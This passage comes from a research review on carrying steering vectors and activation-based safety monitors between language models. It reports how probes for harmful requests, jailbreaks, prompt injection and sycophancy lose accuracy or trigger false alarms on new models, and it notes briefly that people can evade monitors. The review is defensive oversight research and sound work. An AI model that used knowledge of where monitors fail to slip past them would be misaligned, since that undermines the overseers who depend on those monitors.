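This also helps explain why maps fitted in one domain fail in another, as *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) reported for verbal and mathematical reasoning. In Armstrong and colleagues' own tests, maps explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from the domain they were fitted on, but on other domains they did worse than always predicting the average activation.

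However, the 102% figure is weaker evidence of a shared arrangement than it seems. The second model's refusal direction is the difference between its averages over harmful and harmless requests. A map fitted on both kinds of request captures roughly where those averages lie, so it could succeed between any two models that separate them, even if they arrange everything else differently. The 54% from ordinary questions is more informative. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that transfer saves no work here, since 16 requests of each kind are also enough to find the direction directly in the second model.

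Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B only on neutral Wikipedia text. Mean-difference vectors for truthfulness and sentiment, when mapped from one model to another, had 44–93% of the steering effect of the second model's own vectors. In 11 of 12 cases, a mapped probe kept more of its performance than the mapped steering vector did. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

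### Comparing how directions change the output

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, by Murphy and Brostow, compares models by which directions raise which words. A model scores each word $t$ by taking the inner product of its final activation with the word's output vector $u_t$ (leaving normalisation aside). Adding a small vector $\delta$ at an earlier layer changes the final activation by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. The word's score therefore changes by

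$$u_t^\top J\delta=v_t^\top\delta,\qquad v_t=J^\top u_t$$

Adding a small vector along $v_t$ raises the word's score more than adding any other vector of the same length. For example, if the later layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, a word with output vector $(1,1)$ has $v_t=(2,\,0.5)$. A push along the first coordinate then raises the word's score four times as much as an equal push along the second.

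The Jacobian varies with the text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged it over token positions and, for most models, 256 Wikipedia passages. Adding a word's averaged vector halfway through the model it came from made that word the top candidate for 92–100% of words in 18 of the 19 models tested.

They then compared 23 base models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Using 1,456 words that all the models store as single tokens, they computed debiased CKA between models from different families. The CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and was 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The output vectors $u_t$ alone scored 0.64, which means much of the agreement exists before the Jacobian is applied.

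Two controls suggest that the trained layers themselves contribute to the late-layer score. Randomising those layers while keeping the trained output vectors lowered it from 0.78 to 0.57. Removing similarities predicted by word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors lowered it only to 0.72. These controls account for simple word statistics, but not for everything the models could learn from similar text.

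### Fitting on some words and steering with others

A high CKA suggests that a rotation might map one model's word vectors onto another's. To test this, Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes map on 6,000 words and applied it to the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the fitted ones. They did this for 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 of the models.

Their main measure was the side effects of steering. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". For each vector transferred from another model, they recorded the changes in 2,499 other words and correlated them with the changes caused by the receiving model's own vector.

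| Map | Halfway through the network | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after evening out each model's variance across directions | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation therefore achieves 92% of the best linear map's correlation, not of the receiver's own steering effect. Rescaling each model's directions closes most of the remaining gap. The rotation did slightly better than the linear map on the intended word. Halfway through the network, it made that word the top candidate 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for the receiver's own vector.

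This is good evidence that the models' word vectors are arranged in roughly the same shape. It is weaker evidence that the vectors function in the same way across models, because the test compares two vectors inside the same receiving model. When Murphy and Brostow steered two models from different families, each with its own vector for the same word, the side effects had a rank correlation of only about 0.45. So a vector carried into another model can behave much like that model's own vector without reproducing all the effects it had in the original model.

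### From text to images

The same method transferred word vectors from language models to models that process images. In one test, Murphy and Brostow gave Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, an image with a dog in each half. They added a rotated "elephant minus dog" vector from Llama 3.1 8B to the image patches in one half, and Qwen3-VL reported an elephant only in that half. Across many such tests with different objects and source models, it reported the new object only in the steered half 92% of the time.

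| Receiving model and measure | Carried vector | Receiver's own vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 2B: names the new object | 87% | 99% |
| SDXL, an image generator: draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| Image classifiers: rise in the class's score | 3.10 | 13.5 |
| Language models steered from image classifiers: rise in the word's score | 3.11 | 15.7 |

Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, so their agreement with language models is not very surprising. The 19 image classifiers were trained only on pictures and class numbers, so their results are more interesting, but they are also much weaker. The carried vectors had 20–23% of the effect of the receivers' own vectors, and closely related classes shared about two thirds of the rise. Even so, transfer between the classifiers and language models worked in both directions for all 437 pairs.

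The agreement doesn't extend to every vision model. Self-supervised image models, which learn without labels, had activations that agreed with those of language models. But after Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to these image models, their Jacobian-based vectors agreed less with those of language models than the vectors from versions with randomised layers did.

### Why a word vector is not a ring

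Most of this evidence concerns one direction at a time. A direction can transfer between models even when the map between them loses much other information, as *VERS* (2026) found within the Qwen3 family. A steering vector that shortens reasoning worked when moved from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to models with up to 235 billion parameters. But a system built to describe and reconstruct the small model's activations recovered only 33–39% of the variance in two of the larger models, compared with 63% in the small model.

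Shared vocabulary also accounts for part of the transfer. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred steering vectors between models using a map fitted only on output embeddings. In Murphy and Brostow's late-layer test, a linear map between output vectors alone scored 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the rotation, but it did much worse in early layers.

Matching words can't fully explain why directions transfer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied models that were each trained on a different language. It fitted rotations on activations at the ends of translated sentences, then replaced one country's activation with another country's, carried over from the other model. This shifted the receiving model towards the second country's capital, in the receiving model's own language. Murphy and Brostow also fitted a rotation, on the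 activations of isolated words, and used it to carry personality traits between four instruction-tuned models. On average, the carried vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving models' own vectors.

A ring is harder to transfer accurately because its directions have to keep the right proportions. Suppose the text used to fit a ridge map has a spread of $9\lambda$ along one axis of a ring and $\lambda$ along the other. By the formula above, the map keeps 90% of the first axis and 50% of the second, so it turns a circle into an ellipse. The overall fit could still be excellent because the ring accounts for so little of the variance.

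A rotation between spaces of equal width preserves the ring's shape, but it can put the ring in the wrong plane or turn it so that January lands on April. A round ring in the second model therefore doesn't show that the transfer worked. Each mapped month must also land near the second model's own representation of that month and change the model's answers accordingly.

### The missing experiment

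No published study appears to have fitted a map on unrelated inputs and then used it to move a whole ring or curve into another language model. The closest attempts, in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, translate entire activation spaces using anchors, inputs shown to both models. One method describes each input by its cosine similarities to the anchors, which rotation and uniform scaling don't change. Another fits a direct map from the anchors. Both let a component trained on one model's activations work with another's, for example to classify text or reconstruct images. This tests whether the translation preserves enough of the space for a task, but not whether it preserves a particular ring.

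The missing experiment could combine existing methods. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are good candidates because both represent each token with 4,096 numbers, and editing the month ring changes both models' answers.

1. Fit a rotation and a ridge map on text without month names. A second version should also leave out seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach", which Karkada and colleagues found can produce the month ring on their own.
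2. Average the first model's activations for each month, and join the twelve averages with a smooth closed curve $\sigma(u)$, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays.
3. In the second model, take the activation $a$ for a starting month $s$ and move it by the mapped displacement, $a'=a+\big(\sigma(u)-c_s\big)P$, where $c_s$ is the first model's average for that month.
4. Test all 132 changes from one month to another, and compare the answers with those produced by the second model's own ring. Rings with shuffled months and maps fitted on shuffled inputs would serve as controls.
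5. Repeat the test using only the two dimensions of the ring's plane, to check that the ring itself is responsible rather than twelve separate word directions.

Researchers could also steer through the points between months and check whether the answers pass through neighbouring months in order, as Wurgaft and colleagues did within a single model. Smooth movement would suggest that the second model also responds to the curve between the months. Jumps would be harder to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues found steps in early layers even without transfer.

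Fitting the map on the months would make the test much less informative, because a linear map can match almost any two sets of twelve points. If a map fitted on unrelated text carried the ring into the second model, and steering with it changed the answers correctly, that would be strong evidence of a functional match. A failure would be less conclusive, because the text might not vary enough along the ring's axes. Measuring how much of each axis the ridge map preserves would help distinguish this problem from a real difference between the models.

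## Can a safety monitor trained on one model work on another?

Transferring a monitor requires less than transferring a steering vector, because a monitor only reads activations and doesn't depend on how the new model's later layers respond to them. Monitors for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, usually keep most of their accuracy when transferred to another model. Monitors that predict what the model will do transfer less reliably, and some fail completely on particular models.

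### What an activation monitor is and why it breaks

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while a model is in use. It typically computes one score, $w\cdot h+b$, from an activation $h$ and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. The model already computes $h$, so the monitor adds almost no computation. Developers already use such monitors against misuse, and researchers have built others that detect hallucinations or predict wrong answers.

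A monitor's weights are meaningless in another model's coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes performed at chance. Even fine-tuning a model can make a monitor built for it less accurate.

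### When transfer is worth having

If the labelled examples still exist, the easiest solution is to run them through the new model and train a new probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) recommend this wherever possible. Transferring the old probe is useful when the examples have been deleted, can't be shared for privacy reasons, or are kept by the company that sold the monitor.

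Even then, transfer may save little work. Alpman and Altun compared probes transferred from another model with new ones trained on a few labelled prompts from the new model. Matching the transferred probe took at most 4 labels for telling unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe, about 20 for recognising harmful requests or false statements, and 57 for recognising hard maths problems. These figures varied between runs, but they suggest that anyone who can label a few dozen prompts may not need transfer.

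Training a new probe takes more labels when what it detects is rare. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) transferred a toxicity probe from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B without any labels from the second model. The transferred probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random toxic prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.95 (0.5 is chance). A new probe trained on 500 labelled prompts reached 0.90, probably because only about 38 of the 500 were toxic.

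Another alternative is a classifier that reads the text, so it works with any model. Lee and Kondor's word-count classifier scored 0.98 at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Carried probes scored 0.93 on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.67 on Mistral 7B. However, every jailbreak in that test set contained at least one of 50 telltale words. When Lee and Kondor matched toxic and harmless prompts for vocabulary, the word-count classifier scored 0.71 and the carried probe 0.85.

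### Rotating the probe

Alpman and Altun carry a probe with the Procrustes map described earlier:

1. Train a probe $w$ on labelled prompts in the old model, A, using the last token's activation about 60% of the way through the layers.
2. Run 600 unlabelled anchor texts through A and the new model, B, and subtract each model's average anchor activation.
3. Fit the rotation $R$ that best carries A's anchor activations onto B's.
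4. Use $Rw$ as the probe in B.

Since $(Rw)\cdot h_B=w\cdot(R^\top h_B)$, rotating the probe once gives the same result as rotating every new activation back into A's space, and the monitor is still a single dot product.

The map covers only part of the space because, after centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions, while these models have between 2,560 and 4,096. Any part of the probe outside the spanned dimensions is lost. Alpman and Altun estimate that this removes 10% to 30% of the possible agreement between a transferred probe and the new model's own probe.

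### Describing inputs by their angles to anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid fitting a map. They replace each activation with a list of its angles to the anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}$$

Suppose model A places two anchors at 0° and 90° in a plane, and an input at 30°. The input's list of angles to the anchors is (30°, 60°). If model B has the same arrangement rotated by 100°, the anchors are at 100° and 190° and the input is at 130°, so the list is still (30°, 60°). A probe trained on A's lists therefore works on B's without changes. The models can also have different widths, because the length of the list depends only on the number of anchors. However, shifting or stretching one model's activations changes the angles.

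Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers of two models correspond. They use 300 or 600 anchors from the task's training data. They then train a probe on one model's angles, freeze it and apply it to another model's angles.

Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with relative representations on four tasks. With logistic regression probes, the typical AUROC was 0.82 for the rotation and 0.71 for relative representations. But they used anchors from Wikipedia-based text for both methods, so the comparison doesn't show how well relative representations work with anchors from the task itself.

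### How much accuracy survives

Both papers report the carried probe's above-chance AUROC as a fraction of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. This is the recovery score used for steering vectors, with AUROC as the effect and 0.5 as the baseline. If the new model's own probe scores 0.9 and the carried probe scores 0.8, the recovery score is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

Bakker and Louizos tested probes on trivia, the safety of a model's replies, and whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct. Probes carried from one model to another kept at least 85% on average in each area. For this figure, they first chose the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models.

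The averages combine very different results. For probes that identify the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, transfer barely changed AUROC on MMLU, a general-knowledge test (0.962 to 0.959 without choosing the source model). On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, keeping only 58% of its margin above chance. Most of that loss came from one receiving model, Llama 3.2 3B. Every probe transferred to it performed near chance, although a probe trained on its own activations worked well.

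Llama 3.2 3B was also the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, and transfer into weak models was poor elsewhere too. On MMLU, a probe transferred from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.948, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. Transfer in the other direction was near chance.

Alpman and Altun tested six models from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. The table shows typical AUROCs for the 12 pairs among their first four models. Difference-of-means probes use the mean-difference direction described earlier for steering.

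| What the probe predicts | Difference of means, own | Difference of means, carried | Logistic, carried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request is harmful | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Request is unsafe, not just alarming | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| Statement is true | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Maths problem is hard | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| Model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

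Difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on the three properties of the request or problem, and about 86% on truthfulness. On sycophancy (the last row), the new models' own logistic probes scored 0.82, so the carried ones kept less than 40%.

### Why the simplest probe travels best

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two classes. The difference-of-means probe is $w=\mu_1-\mu_0$. Logistic regression behaves more like

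$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class. The inverse gives extra weight to directions with little variation, since even a small difference between the classes is informative there.

Suppose the classes differ by 1 along a strong axis with variance 1, and by 0.1 along a weak axis with variance 0.01. The difference of means gives weights (1, 0.1), and the second formula gives (1, 10). If the activations are normally distributed, the probes' AUROCs on their own model are 0.76 and 0.84. Suppose also that the strong axis matches in another model, but the weak axis maps to a direction with the same variance and no difference between the classes. On that model, the first probe still scores 0.76, while the second drops to 0.69.

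Real models show the same pattern. High-variance directions matched better than low-variance ones for every pair of models and every task that Alpman and Altun checked. On TruthfulQA, they also varied the formula gradually between the two kinds of probe. The last step towards a pure difference of means lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the original model but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 after transfer.

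More training data made transfer worse for a probe close to the second formula. Going from 30 to 300 examples on TruthfulQA raised its AUROC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data apparently fit the probe more closely to the original model. Choosing a probe's settings by its accuracy on the original model can therefore make transfer worse.

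Logistic probes did better than difference-of-means probes in one case, detecting prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the model's instructions. When the test prompts came from a different dataset, carried logistic probes scored 0.84 and difference-of-means probes scored 0.78.

### Why a closer fit did not help

Alpman and Altun found that maps that predicted B's activations more accurately carried probes less well. On anchors left out of the fit, ridge regression's predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true activations, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But probes carried by ridge regression had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Neural networks also fitted the anchors better and carried probes less well, and the pattern persisted with 20,000 anchors.

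The fit mostly measures how well a map handles the directions in which the anchors vary most. The top quarter of directions held about 97% of the anchors' variance, so a map can fit well even if it is inaccurate in the rest. But the other three quarters held 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared length and 40% of the maths probe's.

Ridge regression shrinks weak directions, as described for steering vectors. Here it kept about 88% of the length along the strongest quarter of directions and 12% along the weakest. A probe that weights one strong and one weak direction equally, (1, 1), becomes (0.88, 0.12), which is 37° away from its original direction. A rotation preserves lengths and angles within the space it covers, so it can't distort a probe this way.

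This is consistent with the advantage of difference-of-means probes. Weak directions carry some useful information, which logistic regression tends to overweight and ridge regression tends to erase.

### Predicting the prompt or predicting the model

A harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, so both models have the same labels. But one model may give in to a user's opinion on a prompt where the other doesn't, and a probe that perfectly predicts the first model's behaviour will then be wrong about the second's on that prompt.

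Alpman and Altun separated the effect of this disagreement from the performance lost in transferring the probe to the new model. They first compared the old model's probe scores with that model's behaviour. They then compared the same scores with the new model's behaviour. Finally, they used the transferred probe on the new model's activations. The table gives average AUROCs for difference-of-means probes.

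| Activations and behaviour | All 300 prompts | Prompts where the user contradicted both models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model's activations, old model's behaviour | 0.781 | 0.913 |
| Old model's activations, new model's behaviour | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| New model's activations, new model's behaviour | 0.707 | 0.798 |

When the user contradicted both models, almost all of the loss occurred in the first step. The models behaved alike on only 70% of these prompts, and no map can fix that. Over all 300 prompts, about two thirds of the loss came from carrying the probe between models. The split is uncertain because the test used only 32 claims and four models.

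Some predictions about behaviour transfer well. In Bakker and Louizos's trivia tests, probes carried over from another model predicted which option the receiving model was about to choose with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Just before it answers, a model has to represent its choice in some form, and the probe can detect that directly. Sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on whether the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

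Predicting whether a solution will be correct is an intermediate case. After 128 tokens of a solution, transferred probes scored 0.78 on models in the original group, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on each model itself. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, transferred probes scored 0.52, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the information was available but arranged differently. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its feedforward units, which may have contributed to this difference, but it differs from the other models in many other ways.

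### Which texts can serve as anchors?

Two papers seem to disagree about which texts work as anchors. Lee and Kondor aligned Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen2.5 3B using 5,000 film reviews. The sentiment probe transferred almost perfectly (0.97), but the toxicity probe scored 0.60 and the jailbreaking probe 0.52. When they instead used unlabelled conversations that included toxic ones, the two safety probes scored 0.90 and 0.94. Lee and Kondor conclude that anchors have to cover the concepts the probes detect. But Alpman and Altun used 600 neutral texts from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and their probes for harmful requests scored 0.98.

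| | Anchors | How the models are matched | Main type of probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bakker and Louizos | 300 or 600 from the task | Angles, all layers together | Logistic |
| Alpman and Altun | 600 from SQuAD | Rotation, one layer | Difference of means |
| Lee and Kondor | 5,000 film reviews, or safety text | Regression, one layer | Logistic |

The maps probably explain part of the difference. Lee and Kondor observe that a set of probes depends only on an activation's coordinates along certain directions, so they use regression to predict just those coordinates from the new model's activations. Their regression barely penalized large weights, so the uncertainty of a weight is inversely proportional to how much the anchors vary along its direction. If the film reviews used as anchors vary a tenth as much along one direction as along another, the weight for the first direction is ten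 times as uncertain. Toxic prompts that vary strongly along the first direction then amplify the resulting prediction error.

Alpman and Altun tested a similar regression with a much larger penalty, predicting the old probe's score directly from the new model's activations. With SQuAD anchors, the regression averaged 0.85 on their four tasks, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. With unlabelled anchors from the task itself, both scored about 0.90. So regression does depend more on relevant anchors, but it didn't fail with neutral text.

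The choice of probe also matters, because logistic probes rely more on weak directions. The range of topics may matter too, since Wikipedia covers crime, war and medicine, while film reviews mostly cover films. Neither paper transfers the same probes using both maps and both sets of anchors, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

The papers also disagree about rotations. Lee and Kondor's regression averaged 0.86 over five concepts, and a rotation averaged about 0.74, when given 76,000 rows of text that included the training prompts for every concept. With 500 rows, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Regression may do better when there is enough relevant text to learn how particular directions correspond, because a rotation has too little freedom to benefit from that text.

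Alpman and Altun found that the choice of anchors matters when the test prompts look unfamiliar. For prompt injection from a new dataset, including code, dialogue and other languages in the anchors while keeping their number the same raised the score of difference-of-means probes from 0.78 to 0.89. The mixture made almost no difference on the other four tasks.

### What an average AUROC hides

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Alpman and Altun set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied it to harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. The false-alarm rate rose to 31% for probes carried over from another model and 27% for probes trained on the new model itself, so the main cause was the change of prompts rather than the change of model.

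Setting the threshold on the right kind of prompt brought the typical false-alarm rate back to 5%. At that rate, carried difference-of-means probes caught 81% of unsafe requests, carried logistic probes 51%, and the new model's own difference-of-means probes 86%. The two kinds of carried probe were much closer in AUROC (0.97 and 0.90 over all 30 pairs). With only 125 prompts for calibration, about one in twenty random splits produced more than 10% false alarms. Calibration also requires prompts known to be harmless, so a carried monitor still needs some labelling.

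Even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check alarms. For prompt injection, a probe trained on one model and used on another caught 85% of attacks and falsely flagged 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, about 12 of every 13 alarms are false. A probe trained on the new model itself would have nearly the same problem, because attacks are so rare.

Transfer between some pairs of models is also much worse than average. Alpman and Altun transferred probes from one model to a second and then to a third, as might happen after two upgrades. The typical chain kept at least 96% of the above-chance AUROC of a direct transfer, but the worst kept 47%. Averaging probes transferred from several model families closes about 40% of the remaining gap to the new model's own probe on three tasks. People who try to evade a monitor can reduce its accuracy further.

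Lee and Kondor propose a warning sign that needs no labels from the new model. They measure how much of a probe's squared length lies in the directions that an existing set of probes already reads. Across 18 concepts, this share correlated with AUROC after transfer at 0.74 to 0.80, but only when the map was limited to those directions. Exceptions included a jailbreaking probe that scored 0.93 with only 16% of its squared length in those directions.

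An imperfect monitor can still be useful. When Lee and Kondor used probes transferred from another model to pick the least risky of eight replies, Qwen2.5 3B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 40% to 20%, and Mistral 7B's from 74% to 58%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from almost none to 5% or 6%.

### Why a working monitor is only indirect evidence of a shared ring

Most of these monitors read one direction, so they reduce a ring to a line. Suppose two models both place Saturday and Sunday on one side of a weekday ring but arrange the five working days in different orders. A monitor that detects weekend days could transfer perfectly between the models even though their rings don't match.

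A successful transfer doesn't show that two models use the same direction. On hard maths problems, probes carried over to a new model kept about 95% of their above-chance AUROC, but their average cosine with the new model's own probe was only about 0.13, an angle of 83°. This can happen because AUROC depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. If the gap and the spread are both 13% as large along one direction as along another, the two directions separate the classes equally well.

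Bakker and Louizos provide more direct evidence of a shared arrangement. They took 600 anchors in each of two models, hid which corresponded to which, and tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. But this result describes how whole prompts are arranged, and a calendar ring would contribute little to that arrangement.

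A single threshold along one direction may not be enough to monitor a ring. On a ring of evenly spaced months, no such threshold can pick out just June and December, because they are on opposite sides. But if $x$ is the position along the axis joining them, $x^2$ is largest for exactly those two months. Lee and Kondor prove that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only family of continuous probes with a limited number of parameters that stays the same under every invertible linear map and shift. A quadratic monitor therefore remains quadratic when such a map carries it to another model.

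They also used a quadratic probe to detect when Qwen2.5 7B had either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Combining a risk score and a refusal score linearly gave an AUROC of 0.91, while combining them quadratically gave 0.97. They did not transfer this monitor to another model. Transferring a quadratic monitor for a calendar ring would test more of the ring's shape than transferring a linear one, because the quadratic score depends on how several directions combine.
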